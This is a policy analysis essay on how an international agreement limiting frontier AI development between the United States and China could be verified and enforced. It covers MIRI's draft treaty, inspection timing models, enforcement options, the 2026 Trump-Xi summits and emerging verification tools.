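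The number of items to monitor would be harder to manage for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. New START covered 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, while the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. Counting whole server racks or clusters would reduce the number of items, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody had removed chips from them.

Iraq passed its nuclear inspections while running a secret programme, and a country could similarly pass inspections at its declared data centres while running undeclared ones. The IAEA gained the right to visit undeclared sites only after a failure, but a body supervising AI would need that right from the beginning.

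Arms control offers the least help with interruptions. Monitoring stopped in Iran because of a war and under New START because of a pandemic, so an AI agreement should provide for interruptions too. Since inspectors usually couldn't reconstruct what they had missed, the agreement would need to limit what the chips could do during the gap. MIRI's draft would do this by requiring operators to switch off chips that supervisors can't verify. A looser agreement could allow a grace period of a few days, based on how quickly the site could complete a forbidden training run.

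## Whether a violation could be stopped, and who would decide

When monitoring reveals a possible breach, someone has to decide how to respond, then act before the violator has a dangerous model. Researchers have studied this much less than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess the technology for verifying and enforcing an agreement, but not the institution that would settle disputes and penalise violations.

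Nobody can enforce a rule that is too vague to break. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments points out in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A company could therefore adopt none of them without breaking a promise.

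### From questions to force

The proposals contain eight main responses. MIRI's draft agreement sets the deadlines for questions and inspections. The other speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Who would order it | How fast it could work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Any government in the agreement | An answer within 5 days | A cheat has time to hide evidence |
| Special inspection | The supervising council | Access within 24 hours of the order | Inspectors see secrets |
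| Suspension of a facility | The supervisor, with the host country's help | Hours | Lawful services stop too |
| Loss of chips | The supervising council | Weeks | The owner refuses to hand them over |
| Loss of market access | Governments of the countries where the company sells | Weeks or months | A secret state project carries on regardless |
| Sanctions | Individual governments or the UN Security Council | Months or years | The population suffers and the project continues |
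| Remote shutdown | Whoever controls the chips' licences | At once, or when the licence runs out | One flaw or abuse stops lawful work in many places |
| Sabotage and force | Any government willing to act | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation and war |

At their September summit, the United States and China took a first step towards questioning each other by agreeing to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, calls this an encouraging example of what may be the minimum common ground. Either government could use the hotline to question the other quickly, but the other government could lie in its answers.

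*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could shut themselves down once they reach a cap on their operations. Violators could also lose their licences to run chips offline and face trade restrictions. Governments would still need some way to shut down chips that lack the feature.

### What MIRI's draft says about breaches and outsiders

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, any member country can accuse another of a breach. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection. While inspectors wait to enter, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

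If the council finds a breach, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which under Article XII include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes.

A member can take Protective Actions without the council's permission, but it needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

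The threshold for using force is lower than it sounds, because the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run slightly larger than 10²⁴ FLOP could count as one. The draft requires force to be proportionate, but each government would judge proportionality for itself before acting.

Countries that never joined would be subject to the same powers. The earlier draft, on the companion website for If Anyone Builds It, says that only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that withdraws remains a possible target. MIRI justifies attacks on AI projects as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and calling a training run an armed attack would be very hard to justify.

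Scher and colleagues say similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They prefer to state it, because a clear threat deters better and because the agreement can then limit how countries use force. They also want the threat to deter leaders who believe superintelligence would benefit them.

The draft offers little protection in a dispute between the United States and China, its two most powerful members. The council acts only when both agree, so either can block a finding that it broke the rules, or a later finding that its own airstrike was unjustified. If one thought the other was cheating, it would have to rely on threats, much as it would under MAIM.

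### Penalties when development continues

An agreement that allows AI development can penalise violators by denying them access to markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies test models before deployment and accept independent audits. These countries could do this without permission from the United States or China, and with little risk of war. The threat of exclusion would matter to a company that wants customers, but not to an army training a model for its own use.

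Countries could also punish a cheat by resuming their own development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries that have paused, as the United States and China do from 2035 to 2040 in Plan A. When one secretly advances, the other restarts if it finds out in time.

Restarting is costly for the country that does it, so the threat has to be believable. In Gan's example, each country values its survival at 1 and full control over AI's future at a further 4. It expects half of that control if both race, and a race has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. By restarting, the country therefore recovers

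0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2.

By restarting, it also spends 0.6 more on development than it would by waiting. The chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points, and the added risk to its survival is a further loss of 0.2. It gains 1.2 and loses 0.8 in total, so it would restart, and a potential cheat should expect it to.

The result changes if racing is more dangerous. Gan also runs a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's figures, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. In that scenario, the country would rather let its rival advance than race, so its threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause has made a race less deadly. Racing is less useful as a punishment when people think it is more dangerous. MIRI thinks a race would probably kill everyone, so it has good reason to rely on other penalties.

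### Acting before the violator finishes

To stop a violation, a supervisor must satisfy the condition

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the violator needs.

Suppose a developer starts a secret 100-day training run at a declared site just after a quarterly inspection. Inspectors discover it 90 days later, and governments deliberate for 30 days. By then the run has been over for 20 days, so even the ability to stop it instantly would come too late.

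The table compares some ways to speed this up. The last column assumes that inspectors come at random times with the same average frequency, so the developer can't plan around them. If the average gap between visits is *T* days and governments take *d* days to decide, the chance of stopping the run is 1 − e^(−(100 − *d*)/*T*). This assumes that every visit during the run exposes it.

| Inspections and decision time | Fixed schedule, worst case | Random visits: chance of stopping the run |
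|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 30 days to decide | 20 days late | 54% |
| Quarterly, 5 days to decide | 5 days to spare | 65% |
| Monthly, 30 days to decide | 40 days to spare | 90% |
| Monthly, 5 days to decide | 65 days to spare | 96% |

More frequent inspections help most. Monthly visits instead of quarterly ones save up to 60 days, while a faster decision saves at most 30. Unpredictable visits also help a lot, since a developer who knows the quarterly schedule can be sure of finishing if governments take 30 days to decide.

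Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most checks rises roughly in proportion to their frequency, so monthly checks would cost about three times as much as quarterly ones. They also note that detecting a violation a few hours sooner is pointless if governments then spend days discussing it.

The violator will also get faster as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the 100-day run will take 33 days. Monthly inspections followed by a five-day decision could take 35 days, which would be two days too late, so the supervisor would need continuous monitoring.

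The dispute procedure in MIRI's draft is too slow to stop a fast run at a large site. By the draft's own arithmetic, 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in 28 hours, so an accused country could finish the run before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the complaint. The draft relies on continuous on-site monitoring to prevent such runs. The procedure would be fast enough for a hidden cluster of 100 chips, which would need 117 days by the same arithmetic, provided that somebody found the cluster early.

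Governments could also slow a violator down. Scher and colleagues consider dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need for a violation. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. Keeping them makes the agreement easier to accept but much more dependent on a quick response to violations.

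#### A response time that shrinks during a pause

Gan applies a similar timing condition to whole countries. In this scenario, one country leads by six months when both pause, and the follower might secretly advance to overtake it. This would take the follower 12 months if it began at the start of the pause. Because both countries keep installing chips, it would take 8.6 months if the follower began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. A ten-month response would therefore be in time if the follower began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

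As the time available shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worth the expense after about 19 months. That falls to about 15 months if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and to about 11 if it needs two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement's workable life to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

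Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The general result is that two countries can stay equally far apart in AI capability while each has less and less time to react to the other, and this depends less on the exact numbers. It would be a serious problem for Plan A's five-year pause unless monitoring became cheaper, the countries limited new chips, or cooperation became more valuable to them. In the example, the agreement lasts about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries make a verified commitment to do the same safety research.

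Cheating may not be worth the risk even when it would often succeed. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters the follower, the leader has only a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time, so 68% of attempts would succeed. That much monitoring may be enough to deter a government that weighs risks and benefits as the model assumes, but it would be poor protection against one that misjudged the odds or cared only about winning.

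### Unclear evidence and refused access

Many findings will be ambiguous. A power meter's reading might not match a log, or an employee might report a rumour. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of Plan A, points out that even with good instruments, rivals would have to trust the standards of evidence, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

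Baker and colleagues propose responses that become more severe as suspicion grows:

- **Requests for clarification.** A standing commission of experts from both sides could settle misunderstandings and technical faults, as similar commissions have in arms control.
- **A focused investigation.** The verifier could check more chips, interview more staff or send more analysts to the suspicious site. Since this is a nuisance for the operator, it also encourages careful record-keeping.
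- **More intrusive checks.** Automated tests could report more than a yes or no. The operator's own employees could then read the relevant files, and the verifier's staff would do so only if that failed.
- **A precautionary pause.** In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
- **A partial penalty.** Governments could impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole of it with some probability.

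Partial penalties are meant to stop a country from combining many small, deniable violations into a large one. If the penalty for a deliberate breach is $1 billion and investigators think there is a 20% chance an incident was deliberate, a penalty of $200 million would make repeated "accidents" expensive. It would also punish honest operators for bad luck, so it's easier to justify for a pattern of incidents than for the first one.

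False alarms are most expensive when they lead to a pause. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 10,000 chips for 30 days would waste $14.4 million of computing. If every suspicious finding led to such a pause and only one in ten were a real breach, pauses at innocent sites would waste about $130 million for each violation stopped. Governments might find that worth paying to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be foolish to pay it over missing paperwork. The loss would be greater if the chips ran services that people relied on.

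If a country refused to let inspectors in, Baker and colleagues would presume that it had broken the rules, as governments do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without this presumption, any country that cheated could avoid the consequences by refusing inspections. But a country may have another reason to refuse. Iran, for example, has complained that its enemies use inspections as cover for military strikes. A refusal should therefore be enough to justify a pause or a loss of chips, but it is weak evidence for starting a war.

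MIRI's draft includes terms meant to make refusing an inspection harder to defend. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who come from lists the technical body prepares in advance. Inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The cap prevents harassment, but if a country had 100 equally suspicious sites and one contained a secret project, 20 random inspections would have a 20% chance of reaching it.

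### When a finding changes nothing

North Korea shows that enforcement can fail even when detection succeeds. After inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in 1992, the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Governments had about 14 years to act between the finding and the test. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons programme. Faster inspections would have made little difference, because no government was willing to take the steps needed to stop the programme.

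Powerful countries can be even harder to restrain. About ten years ago, an international panel in The Hague unanimously rejected China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea. Browne (2026) recalls in *China's maritime playbook for AI* that China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" and that China stepped up its intimidation of its neighbours. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them.

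According to Prospect's *The ICC is a ‘dead man walking’. It doesn’t have to be* (2026), the White House has sanctioned 11 judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court over the court's actions towards the United States and Israel. Some court officials had their credit cards cancelled, and the chief prosecutor and his staff lost access to email accounts. Officials who ruled against a large American AI project could reasonably fear the same treatment.

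Legal limits on force are also fragile. Goldston, in *Trump has made the case for International Law*, quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying that classifying the 2026 strikes on Iran under international law would have "relatively little effect". States could dismiss Article XII's rules about proportionality in the same way. Goldston adds that states still obey many international rules, such as those on trade and fishing, because predictability suits them. An AI agreement between great powers would probably have to work the same way, with each side complying mainly so that the other would keep complying.

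### Who controls the supervisor

A supervisor that can close data centres needs limits on its own power. MIRI's two drafts have very different voting rules:

| Decision | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China must agree |
| Finding that a country broke the rules | Majority of the council | The United States and China must agree |
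| Emergency change to a threshold | The agency's head alone, for 30 days | The technical body's head alone, for 30 days |
| Protective Action | Any member, with a later review by the council | Any member, with a later review by the United States and China |
| Amendment | No member may object | The United States and China must agree |

The earlier draft would create a faster and fairer court, but a great power could still ignore it. The later draft avoids votes that its two leading members, the United States and China, would defy, but it lets them protect themselves. Smaller countries lose most from the change, because the two could jointly order inspections of smaller countries' sites while remaining immune themselves.

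The later draft is also worse for data protection. Under the earlier draft, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The later draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, so that each can reach its own conclusions. This would help them check each other, but also give them inspection results and monitoring data from every other member.

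Baker and colleagues would limit the damage by supervising only projects that use thousands of chips and by having machines examine the sensitive data and report only whether the operator had complied. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could switch off a rival's data centres.

The provisions for appeals are less developed. The earlier MIRI draft lets a government appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a training run, but contains no separate appeal against an order to pause one. A government could raise a formal dispute instead, but a company or researcher would have to persuade their government to do so, which could be difficult if that government wanted the project closed.

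Emergency changes to the rules have a 30-day limit, so an official can't tighten the rules indefinitely without the council's approval. A Protective Action must end when the technical body certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target surrenders or destroys the equipment, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The agreement itself has no end date, but members would review it every three years.

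#### Whether the safeguards take too long

Every additional approval takes time, and a cheat can use a dispute about evidence to continue training. Scher and colleagues therefore propose short deadlines. They hope that decisions within hours or days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack, but acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a government from acting when it believes its security is at stake. Deadlines also can't make council members agree. If China rejected an American complaint on the first day, the United States would still not get an inspection.

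Baker and colleagues also describe chips and sealed servers that would block forbidden work from running. If these safeguards were reliable, the speed of detection would no longer matter for the chips they covered. Governments would make the slow, careful decisions earlier, when agreeing on what to block.

Where prevention isn't possible, a temporary pause is probably the best compromise between speed and fairness. In the example of the 100-day run, inspectors who could suspend the site as soon as they found the violation would stop the run on day 90. Governments could then take their 30 days to examine the evidence while the chips were off. If the suspension lapsed unless several parties renewed it, the supervisor couldn't keep a site closed on suspicion alone. Inspectors couldn't suspend work at a hidden site without the host government's help. If that government was running the project,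 the only quick options left would be sabotage and force.

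## Whether the United States and China would accept it

Remote supervision would require each country to let its main rival watch some of its most valuable work. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why governments seldom agree to anything similar. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. For example, an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns how to attack it.

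An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring meets two conditions:

1. It catches enough cheats to make cheating unprofitable.
2. What it reveals costs each side less than the agreement is worth.

In the earlier payoff example, each rival got 3 if both paced and 1 if both raced, so each gained 2 from an agreement. Cheating left a rival worse off on average than complying once the supervisor caught more than a third of cheats. The table adds invented losses for the secrets that monitoring would expose.

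| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of what it reveals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0.1 | Cheating pays, so both race |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 1 | Each side is better off by 1 than if both raced |
| Full access | 95% | 2.5 | Each side is worse off by 0.5 than if both raced |

Only limited inspections would work here. If the prize were the larger 21 from the same example, only full access would catch enough cheats, and both sides would rather race than grant that access.

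Supervision would have to detect violations reliably without exposing secrets, and AI makes both hard. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring dominance will want nearly perfect detection. Secrets are also easy to steal, since a copy of the weights or a short description of a training method could save a rival years of work. An enemy could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage.

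Even talks about AI safety can reveal useful information to the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued such talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could reasonably treat that as a reason to say very little.

### Advance notice of large training runs

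Daley applies this theory to an agreement that wouldn't require either country to slow down. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size before it began, and let monitors follow it. Undeclared runs above that size would be illegal.

National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would compare a narrow selection of these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

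Advance notice would give each country time to prepare for the other's new models. If the rule required 60 days' notice before a 100-day training run, the rival would have 160 days to prepare instead of learning about the model on its release.

Daley thinks both countries might want such warning if they expected development to continue, doubted that a small lead would last, and worried more about the expense of an emergency response to a surprise than about losing secrecy. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind would still welcome warnings, but the country ahead would have little reason to give them.

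The present race partly fits his conditions. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But these scores do not reliably show who would win if AI began to automate its own research. The United States has far more computing power, so its leaders may still believe they could turn a small lead into a lasting one.

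Daley mainly argues that solving one problem with verification can make another worse. Suppose the secretariat receives hourly power readings and catches half of all undeclared runs. Better software raises the detection rate to 80%, but also lets analysts work out from the readings how efficient a developer's methods are. The developer's government responds by supplying only daily totals, and the detection rate falls to 40%. Opponents of the agreement then point to the 60% of undeclared runs that would be missed and demand more access than before.

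The numbers are invented, but a similar political problem arose in 1963, in the dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven. Daley's argument means that a more accurate instrument won't necessarily make an agreement easier to reach, particularly if it also collects more information. The argument doesn't show that every improvement will backfire.

### Limiting what the verifier learns

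Cankaya's auditing room and the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could interrupt this cycle. Both keep the raw data inside sealed machines and give the verifier only a verdict, leaving almost no data outside for better methods to analyse. If each of 100 sites produced one yes-or-no verdict a day, the verifier would receive at most 36,500 bits a year, which is about 4.6 kilobytes, or less than two pages of text.

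Some Chinese researchers favour a similar approach. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing the model's weights or data. That is true for samples of a model's answers, but proving an entire frontier training run would take far too much computation, as the zkLLM figures showed.

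Sealed machines would also do little to help find undeclared data centres. Inspectors would have to visit unfamiliar buildings, question staff and follow up rumours, and a yes-or-no answer could not convey everything they learned. Daley's agreement would need such searches too, because a ban on undeclared runs would have little effect if nobody looked for them.

The equipment could also create new security risks. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how to build verification systems. They emphasised that great powers' hacking abilities are easy to underestimate and that the equipment mustn't give intruders another way in. Even a government that accepts the mathematics of a sealed auditing room might not want a rival's hardware in its best data centre.

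### The September summit

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed to move from "opaque to more transparency".

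Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The American account of the summit announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two measures but called the technology AI.

According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to use their own strengths rather than guard against each other. He also wanted them to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. In the same account, Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and called for more cooperation. Around that time, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*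 (2026).

The announcement left most of the incident channel's design for later. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what information the governments would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Australian breach shows why domestic reporting comes first, since the American government could hardly have warned Australia before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done.

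A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. According to the scholar Carla Freeman, cited in the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Chinese officials won't communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. That could be too slow for an automated cyberattack.

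### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanges about how to test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and had agreed that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously.

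According to Xinhua's less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the United States and China should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

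A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI could mean that a human chooses each target, or only that a human approves a plan that software then carries out. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had already urged the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they couldn't use the same words to justify different practices. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A power meter or network tap couldn't show whether an officer had made a decision or just approved one made by software.

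UDN reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November for the next exchange. Even if that meeting took place and achieved everything Bessent had expected, it would have given the two countries shared knowledge about testing but no way to check each other's models.

The two countries kept competing during the talks, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the agreement on human control had nothing to do with competition. That may be true of a rule about military operations, but an agreement that limited computing power would be harder to separate from competition.

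### Which promises anyone can check

Of the year's diplomatic and political steps, only the White House Accord of 29 September includes outside checks. The accord is a domestic American document, so China isn't a party to it, and its controls and audits are voluntary. It doesn't oblige anyone to prove anything to China, though it could help a later agreement by getting American companies used to auditors.

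The United Nations has provided advice and a place to talk. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, and its foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). The American government rejects global governance of AI altogether.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief suggests verification could draw on audit records, reports from hardware and whistleblower protections. It also warns that company self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. But the board only advises the Secretary-General, and its brief gives no one the power to inspect.

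| Step | What it provides | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Talks about risks, benefits and testing | None |
| Incident channel | A way to report serious incidents | None |
| Shenzhen agreement | A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions | None announced |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls at six American companies | Voluntary audits, with no role for China |
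| UN work | Debate and expert advice | None |

War on the Rocks (2026) describes the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries agreed on measures to prevent crises at sea.

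Confidence-building measures can last for decades, but governments can easily abandon them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on such measures.

Experts disagree about how much further the two countries could go. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control wasn't yet a suitable framework. He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data needed to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told another panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

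Kyle Chan of Brookings was more hopeful. He suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the governments would discuss a few incidents, partly from public information, and add more over time. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends exchanging methods for testing models, and cites Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" discussions and actions. If each country improves safety at home, neither has to give the other access, but neither can tell whether the other has done what it promised.

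The two governments also organize their work on AI differently. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while responsibility in Washington is spread across several agencies. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. American testers would therefore have no obvious counterpart. Asia Society expects a process lasting at least one to two years to produce several linked arrangements, such as technical exchanges and political oversight, rather than a single arms control treaty.

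### A paper with Chinese and Western authors

Researchers have gone further into verification than diplomats have. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese, American and European authors. It examines how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. "AI must be safe" is too vague to verify, for instance, but a verifier could try to establish that a particular model passed an agreed test before release.

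Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. The methods described in earlier sections suggest how the three might work together on that claim:

- **Oversight:** evaluators could watch the test and interview the staff who ran it.
- **Proof:** cryptographic evidence could show that the model answering customers was the one that had passed.
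- **Infrastructure:** network taps or features in the chips could help show that the data centre wasn't running another model.

These methods balance assurance and secrecy differently. Evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to specify, but they may also learn the most confidential information. Cryptographic proofs reveal very little, but each covers only a narrow claim. Taps can cover more of a data centre's work, but both governments must trust the equipment. Using all three makes sense because a weakness in one is less likely to defeat the others.

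Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They don't claim that governments are ready to adopt such a system. They also consider how the United States and China could do research and development that both would trust. This matters because Chinese experts are unlikely to accept an American design they had no part in testing, especially after the dispute over Nvidia's chips.

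Participants in the Berkeley workshop found that mainland China had an emerging AI safety community but almost nobody working on verification for treaties, so joint work would start with few people. A paper with Chinese co-authors is therefore a useful step, though it isn't evidence of the Chinese government's position.

### Who is building the tools

Two small companies have moved from designs to pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects. Amodo, one of the two companies, is combining network taps with DiFR, the method for checking a model's answers, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on power analysis.

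Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so the project should provide better evidence than a demonstration by a company with a product to sell. But a method that works on a few racks might fail in a data centre with 100,000 chips, where the traffic is much heavier and a cheater has more places to hide work.

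Amodo wants governments and AI companies to say which claims they most need to verify. Some tools are useful for checking many rules, while others would check only one. If officials don't choose those claims soon, engineers could spend years perfecting a test for whether chips are training or running models, then find that the agreement limits automated research instead.

A research community is also forming. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) in San Francisco in May, with speakers from Anthropic, RAND, MIT and elsewhere. The programme included many unsolved questions, such as how to detect large undeclared training runs, how to account for training that involves several models, and which physical signals a cheat couldn't fake.

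Cankaya calls the field tiny and says shortages of talent and funding are holding it back. If the UN board's most optimistic experts are right that tens of millions of dollars would be enough, the shortages probably reflect low priority more than high cost.

Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much ready-made verification tools would influence leaders. Some thought the tools would remove the most common argument for racing, that nobody can trust a rival to slow down. Others expected governments to keep racing in the belief that the benefits outweighed the risks. Both views could be right at different times. Verification can't make governments want restraint, but if an accident suddenly did, they would need tools that already worked.

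Estimates of deployment time depend on the rule. Harack and colleagues at Oxford think governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Their estimates range from several months for network equipment to about five years for checking rules on data-centre computation. Baker and colleagues at RAND expect methods that rely on people to be ready before the new hardware. Amodo doesn't give a date for deployment.

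Waiting five years would make supervision much harder. If algorithms keep improving at the rate assumed earlier, a run that now takes 292 days on 10,000 H100s would take little more than a day by then. If the tools were ready in two years, the same run would take 32 days, which would give inspectors some time to notice it.
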